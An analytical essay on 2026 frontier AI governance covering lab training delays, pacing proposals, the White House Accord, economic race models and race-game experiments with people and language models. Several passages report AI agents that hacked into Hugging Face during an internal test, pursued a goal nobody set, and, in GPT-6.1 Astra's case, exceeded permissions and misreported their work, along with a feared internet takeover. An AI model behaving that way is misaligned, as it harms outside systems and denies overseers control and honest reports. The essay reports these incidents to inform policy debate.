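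This is the clearest of the three cases because OpenAI had a finished product and a launch month, found specific faults in testing, and gave up the launch. The announcement was conveniently timed, one day before technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI safety. But OpenAI lost weeks of sales, and a company interested only in publicity could have promised more testing and launched anyway.

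### The pretraining delay and the 14-day rule

Anthropic delayed a model at a much earlier stage. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining of its next model would start in January instead of November, or later if safety progress was unsatisfactory. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (getting it to act as people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

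Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to add more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. These changes may matter more than the dates, because after six weeks without extra staff, the same people would still be working on these problems in January.

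Under a separate rule for research, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei compared this to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic calls the measures experiments and has not made them permanent.

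The best public model has recently gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 1.6 points every six weeks. Anthropic should lose no more than that if the delay does not grow, and less if better preparation makes the training run go more smoothly. Amodei called the delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also about a third of the four-month lag between GPT-5.4 Pro and Kimi K3.

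The delay costs no revenue at first, because a model that starts pretraining in November would not reach customers for months. Anthropic could use the reserved chips to serve customers in the meantime. It had also just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, enough to pay for about two years of computing at its third-quarter rate. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors saw no serious threat to the company's sales. Part of the rise probably came from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes.

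### What safety frameworks require

Each of these labs has a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities and sets out what the company must do when a model reaches them. In August OpenAI determined that Astra models might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. It therefore required "the strictest level of security safeguards" for any work involving them. A significant number of computing jobs stopped until staff had moved them to better-protected systems, starting with safety and alignment jobs.

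The rules broadened after the summer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by customers, and requires "a safety review to advance to the next stage". During research, the company relies mainly on isolation, with no live internet access, because it can't yet trust the model's alignment. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases.

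In the version of its framework published in April 2025, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company first had to confirm that the risk had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. The reasoning is that one careful company protects almost nobody by withholding a dangerous ability that is already on sale elsewhere.

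That argument works for releasing a model but is weaker for training one. If a rival already sells a model that helps with cyberattacks, releasing a second one adds only a little danger. But if a lab trains a model that might escape its controls, the risk of escape adds to whatever risk the rival is creating.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed the pledge, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep it because some rival would always refuse. If each company waits for the others, they can all keep their promises whether all of them stop or none do. Anthropic's November delay had no such condition, which makes it a stronger commitment in that respect. Competition still shaped how the company described the delay. Its share prospectus warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

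### The calls for pacing

In July 2026, staff at AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. Mowshowitz argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most of the letter's signers want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want it to, but object to much faster progress in which AI improves itself at a speed people can't follow. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing AI to braking a car, and pacing it to not strapping a rocket to the car.

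Amodei (2026) took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four weeks after Anthropic had said it had no need to slow down. He said he changed course because AI was helping to build its successors and so had been advancing much faster since the summer, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a group of models could pursue a goal nobody had set. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

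Amodei's plan has three steps. First, labs give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments seek an understanding with China. The second step may need the government's help because competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

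Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. He argued that the models of that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from them, whereas today's models show the faults that researchers need to study. This is a good argument for using extra time on alignment, but it also suits the interests of his company, which spent the intervening years catching up with OpenAI.

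Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). Greg Brockman later signed the White House Accord for OpenAI, though the Accord asks for much less than Altman had endorsed.

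President Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". Opponents of a slowdown also argued that it would let China overtake the United States.

In September the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline can help the two governments deal with an accident, but it doesn't slow the labs in either country. Amodei's third step would work only if Chinese developers also accepted limits, which would be much harder to verify than a hotline.

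In the second essay, Amodei moved from voluntary steps to proposals for law. These were risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successor, and the power to block models whose safeguards are no longer adequate for their abilities. Under the speed limit, developers would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. But the essay gives no values for the capability thresholds, which would largely determine how strict the law was.

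### What six companies signed at the White House

On 29 September Trump and the heads or representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes it at length. Each company commits to four layers of control:

- It monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not break into computer systems.
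- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The text leaves open whether Congress should one day turn these steps into law.

The Accord sets no limit on speed, such as a waiting period, a ceiling on training or a level of ability at which a company must stop. A company has to fix the problems its auditor finds, but it has no deadline, so it could release a model before fixing them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is also no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different tests.

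Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility, while Amodei called it only a start. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

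Self-regulation looked weak on the day of the signing. During Altman's conference speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one in the Accord's second layer can raise a warning, but executives still have to act on it. The board committee is supposed to step in when they don't, but it can do so only if the warnings reach it.

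### Can outsiders check a delay?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see the run begin. Tech Trenches argues that the company is therefore the only source for both the plan and the delay, and that it alone decides when the safety work is good enough. OpenAI's pauses were also hard to follow. The company says it restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, but The Indian Express reported in mid-September that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Outsiders can't tell whether these were the same run.

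Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement there could have serious legal consequences. Even Tech Trenches accepts that something changed. But Anthropic did not say in the prospectus whether it would have been ready to start in November anyway.

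Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they could see training schedules and publish their findings. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. This is a real difficulty because an evaluator who can confirm a delay will also learn a lot about what the lab plans to build.

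Critics also point out that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. It paused general releases of new frontier models only after that, until it could detect misuse better. These dates undermine any claim that Anthropic put safety ahead of sales throughout the autumn. They conflict less with pacing as Amodei defines it, which allows training and releases to continue as long as safeguards keep up.

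### Would regulation protect the leaders?

Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable rules as early as October 2025, when he attacked its co-founder Jack Clark. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed in the danger. A rule can still help its author's company even if the author means well.

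After the second essay, the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam argued that companies rich enough to employ large legal teams would write the rules and shut out competitors. He also asked who would supervise the officials with the power to block a model, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the first objection, but a company that grew large enough to reach the frontier would have to meet all the requirements at once.

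Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects from the opposite direction. He wants regulation and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doesn't think the industry should set its own pace, least of all the company that is ahead. A general slowdown does tend to preserve the labs' current ranking. However, the waiting period would most hinder whichever lab gains most from using its newest model in research, and Anthropic has told investors that its future depends on doing that. The proposal therefore isn't simply a way to protect Anthropic's position, though the details of the law could make it one.

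Hassabis supported pacing in September, and Google then released four Gemini 4 models between October and 18 November. If Google takes customers while Anthropic waits, other labs will be less willing to copy the delay. Amodei hopes for the reverse, a "race to the top" in which job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for its safety practices. OpenAI quickly promised to admit evaluators, which fits that hope, but it had less to lose from doing so than from postponing a training run.

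### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. The effect could easily be this small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses only the progress that depended on having the new model sooner. Its rivals also keep working, and one of them may reach a dangerous capability first.

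The estimate is a good reason not to treat the delay as a solution, but it covers only one of the delay's purposes. Anthropic also wanted to protect the new model's weights. If the extra security work prevents a theft, it could keep a dangerous model from rivals or criminals for months.

The 14-day rule is similarly mild. At the recent pace of progress, a 14-day wait leaves researchers with a model about half a point weaker on Epoch's scale. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would widen the gap to between 2.3 and 3.5 points. Research would continue with older models. A lab would also have to decide honestly which work counts as safety, because techniques that make a model more reliable often make it more useful too.

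Withholding models from release does even less to slow research. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker, so a stronger model can speed up work on its successor whether or not customers can buy it. A lab that withholds its best model may widen its research lead, since competitors can't use the model or train on its outputs. Anthropic could have benefited this way from Mythos between February and June, long before it adopted the 14-day rule.

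Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding faults that the developer missed, as they do in public models. And a model can do harm without reaching customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and postponing the model's launch would not have stopped them.

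## What race models and experiments predict

Anthropic's hope that other labs will copy its restraint depends on how rivals respond when one lab slows down. Economists study such questions with race models, in which each competitor chooses what is best for itself given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, no competitor would gain by changing only its own choice.

### Cutting safety to win

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early AI race model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

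If each team knows the others' capabilities and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the strongest team can choose a safety level no higher than its lead in capability. With a capability of 0.7 against a rival's 0.5, it can choose a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If it chose a higher level, the rival could win by cutting its own safety almost to zero.

The average lead shrinks as more teams join the race. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average lead with n teams is 1/(n + 1). Going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from a third to a sixth, which raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

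Knowledge of rivals' progress also increases the risk. If two teams knew neither their own capability nor each other's, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50% chance of disaster. With full knowledge, the chance would rise to 67%, because a leading team that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

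Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why the heads of AI labs warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology. It also means a lab can sincerely want rules that bind everyone, and benefit from them, yet be unwilling to slow down alone.

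Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the danger on one side of the critical size and raises it on the other. According to the University of Chicago's account, extra resources are more likely to improve safety when there are few firms. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a small market.

### Racing ahead of safety

In the 2016 model, each team chooses once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. A firm's speed ranges from 0, a pause, to 1, all-out racing. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits.

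A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's does. Take the simplest case, in which the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

| Risk of disaster | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
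| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent all-out racing |

Racing advances capability faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits therefore grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is worthwhile when that extra growth outweighs the risk. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way, so it will slow down alone only if the risk is even higher.

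With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.6, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down on its own. If safety research sped up to g = 0.75, the firms would give up less growth by pacing. The cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and permanent racing would no longer be an equilibrium at that risk.

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building an AI model and deploying it, during which a firm can build a lead that its rival can't see or respond to. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a risk of 0.9, firms can sustain pacing if the lag is no more than 0.61 units of time. At a risk of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09. The units are arbitrary, but the limit is about seven times as long at the higher risk, so firms need to see each other's progress sooner when the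 danger seems moderate than when it seems high.

This differs from the 2016 result, that knowledge of rivals is dangerous, because the teams in that model choose only once. They can use the knowledge only to judge how much safety they must give up. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to catch cheating and threaten to resume the race. Frontier labs do compete repeatedly, but their best models can stay hidden for months, as Mythos was from most customers between February and June. Outside evaluators inside the labs would help only if rivals could learn what the evaluators saw.

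### Why three labs go faster than they want to

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the gap between what each lab chooses alone and what all of them would choose together. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs picks a constant share of its computing power for capability research. Safety research gets 5% and customers get the rest. A lab's expected payoff is

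chance that no lab causes a catastrophe × discount for arriving late × (value of the lab + prize × chance of winning it)

The prize is commercial leadership, worth three times the value of one lab. Arriving a month earlier multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by about 1.08, and a year earlier by 2.5. The later lab can still win, as it could in a market where customers switch to a newer model.

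In Gan's model, danger comes from using a powerful AI system and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge grows every month and reduces both dangers. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the dangers of that level.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by enough. The minimum reduction is

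common rule for all labs: r = 0.25%

each lab choosing alone: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

Here r is the monthly discount rate, N is the number of labs, κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab's research adds to a danger that all three share, but each lab counts only its own third of the harm. The other term represents the chance to take the prize from rivals. The prize gives the three labs as a group no reason to hurry, since one of them will win it anyway.

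| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with the prize decided by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Replacing the contest with a lottery removes about 90% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. This somewhat overstates the contest's importance, because the contest and labs' failure to count all the harm from their own research reinforce each other. If labs first had to count all that harm, removing the contest would account for only 39% of the difference. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

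### What happens when a lab halves its research

A lab that puts x% of its computing power into research arrives after T months:

T = 12 × log₂(1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1))

The 18 is the length of the takeoff at a 50% share, and the 12 is the number of months in which research capacity doubles. For a lab that cuts its share from 50% to 25%, the square root is 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828, so

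T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.414 × 1.828) = 12 × log₂(3.586) = 22.1 months

In Gan's model, a lab that halves the computing power it uses for research arrives only about four months later. Gan assumes that research has diminishing returns, so half the computing power still gives 71% of the pace. The supply of chips also keeps growing, so a slower lab has more of them by the time it reaches the later stages.

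Even this small delay leaves a lab worse off if it acts alone. Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to 27%, while the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 72%. With Gan's figures, its expected payoff drops by about 1%, and each of its two rivals gains about 16%. If all three labs halved their research, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 66% and each lab's expected payoff would rise by about 35%. Each lab would therefore like its rivals to slow down, but would prefer a rule that applied to all three.

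### More labs, one-sided restraint and open source

In the main version of Gan's model, each lab races harder as more labs join. Two labs each put 11% of their computing power into research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most they can after setting aside 5% for safety. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. This version assumes that an extra lab adds no danger if the pace stays the same. If every lab instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as others join, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

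Restraint by one lab reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A common rule at the same level would lower it to 6%, so the lone lab achieves 27% of that reduction.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to the University of Chicago's account, rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times the value of a lab, where N is the number of labs. That threshold is 3 times the value of a lab when there are three labs and 24 times when there are six. Below it, rivals speed up, so a lone pledge in a crowded industry could make the others race harder.

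Open source could slow the race, at least in an ideal form. If every lab published every capability finding immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would increase the danger from everyone's models. Each lab would then weigh the whole danger and slow to the pace of the common rule. Reality falls short of this ideal, according to Gan, because labs publish late, keep some research private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

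The White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in Gan's model, because it sets safety checks but no speed limit. The checks could still lower the risk if they made labs do more safety work. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% at every lab would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. But the labs would respond to the safer conditions by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. The same amount of safety work combined with a common rule on speed would cut the chance to 4%. Gan doesn't model how well the audits work, so the Accord could do better or worse than these estimates.

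### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

Gan took two inputs, the 18 months that racing labs would need and the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Both are judgements, not measurements. Gan also set the labs' research share at 50% and then chose κ, the importance of arriving early, to make that share an equilibrium. The calculation therefore shows how much longer labs would take under a common rule if the inputs were right, but it can't show that real labs will take 18 months.

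Gan based the productivity of safety research in the model on another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that strict safety rules would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that the prize makes up half of the industry's value, and that labs discount the future by 3% a year.

The 75% figure matters most. When Gan reran the calculation with 25%, the best common research share rose from 0.06% to 0.72%. By the arrival formula, that shortens the coordinated takeoff from 69 months to about 48, which is still far longer than 18. The contest with rivals then accounts for less than half of the difference in risk, averaged over both orders.

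If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes a 50% research share an equilibrium, because labs would want to go faster even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a fast takeoff, so the comparable estimate for Gan's model should be higher, but it might not be above 12%. The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

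Another weakness of Gan's model is that labs earn nothing from customers during the race. When there are four labs, each puts 95% of its chips into research and serves no customers. Real labs need customers' money to pay for their chips, so they couldn't race that hard, and perhaps couldn't slow down as easily as the common rule requires. The direction of Gan's results is more believable than the exact number of months.

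### Paid players in a two-company race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played as one of two competing companies and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

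Players also earned a few points per round:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split them if they were level. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

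| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups and found practically no difference between them (0.03 standard deviations). They added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation. Players' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices.

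The incentives help to explain why even a maximum risk of 90% did not deter people. Against a rival who plays Safe in all nine rounds, always playing Safe earns 59 points and always playing Unsafe earns an average of 12. Playing Unsafe just once earns an average of 99, because one Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize and carries a 10% risk of losing everything. Taking a few risks was therefore not necessarily reckless.

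The most reliable pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round, depending on what else the analysis included. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout.

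The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the analysis left out players' first choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further ahead went with higher odds of choosing Unsafe next. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

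The experiment can show that people match a rival's risks even when the rules and stakes stay the same. It can't show that competition caused the risk-taking, because every player had a rival. It also can't show how often companies would cut corners. The players had about 20 minutes, a few pounds at stake and no way to talk to each other, whereas a lab has a board, lawyers, and staff who can object or leave. The setback also affected only the winner, while a dangerous AI model could harm people outside the race.

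### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe at very different rates:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
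| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

A model's average can be close to the human one even when its behaviour is quite different. Human players ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, while most models stayed within a narrow range. Claude Opus 5 responded to the maximum risk far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe nearly every time when it was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

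Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Risk-taking did not rise steadily with the number of companies, but the payoffs also changed with that number, so this is a poor test of the theory.

The wording of the instructions mattered much more. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk rather than avoided it raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. We can therefore infer little about the companies from differences between their models. A high rate for Gemini is not evidence that Google cuts corners on safety, because a different prompt might have produced a low rate.

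It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers audited a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The audit didn't cover the stronger models in the table, which may do much better.

### The predictions and the record

Both the 2016 model and the experiment suggest that a company under pressure from a rival will take more risk. Google partly fits this pattern, since it released four models in quick succession after falling behind in the summer of 2026, but a short schedule doesn't prove poor testing. The most serious known incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, came from OpenAI, which was near the top.

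The best-documented acts of restraint also came from leading developers. Anthropic withheld Mythos when it believed it was months ahead, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which the leader waits while the follower races to catch up. A simpler explanation is that the leaders have the most capable models, so they reach dangerous abilities first and have more to hold back.

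Having more competitors did not clearly lead individual labs to release models faster. In 2026 Moonshot and Meta joined the top ranks, yet OpenAI took longer between releases of its main models. Anthropic did speed up in the first half of the year, but METR guesses that most of the speedup in the company's research came from AI assistance. Release dates are also a weak test of theories about how firms divide resources between speed and safety, and labs don't publish that division.

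Open weights have not visibly slowed anyone either. Anthropic released a stronger model within days of Kimi K3's announcement. Gan's result doesn't really apply here, because it requires every lab to publish immediately, and the leaders mostly don't. A leader can read the research that followers publish and still get ahead, so the labs still compete.

The record of whether rivals match restraint is closer to Gan's model than to the more hopeful one. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was withholding Mythos. In September, the heads of rival labs supported pacing, and OpenAI copied the promise to admit outside evaluators, which requires little sacrifice. Google's four releases came afterwards. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra 16 days after Amodei's essay, but its own tests had found faults that gave it a reason to do so regardless. Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November,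 too recently to show how others will respond.

### When competition rewards safety

None of these race models lets a lab win customers by being safer. In practice, a business that gives an AI agent access to its files will pay for one that stays within its permissions and reports honestly what it did. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on both points, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to withhold it. A monopolist would have less to fear from selling a careless agent, because its customers would have no competitor to switch to.

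Investors may reward caution too. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay, though index funds were probably part of the reason. In Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case, firms restrain themselves even without help from customers, because a disaster would end their own profits.

Customers pay for protection from failures that hurt them and that they can notice, so the incentive to prevent failures is weaker when the harm falls on others. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during an internal test, before the agents had any customers. Markets find it even harder to price a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe, because everyone bears that risk whichever supplier they chose.

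Making labs pay for harm to outsiders would narrow that gap, and Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing liability as one of the next measures. Their results give reason not to rely on it alone. In their game, the player who took the risk bore the entire loss, yet more than half of the choices were Unsafe even with a maximum risk of 90%.
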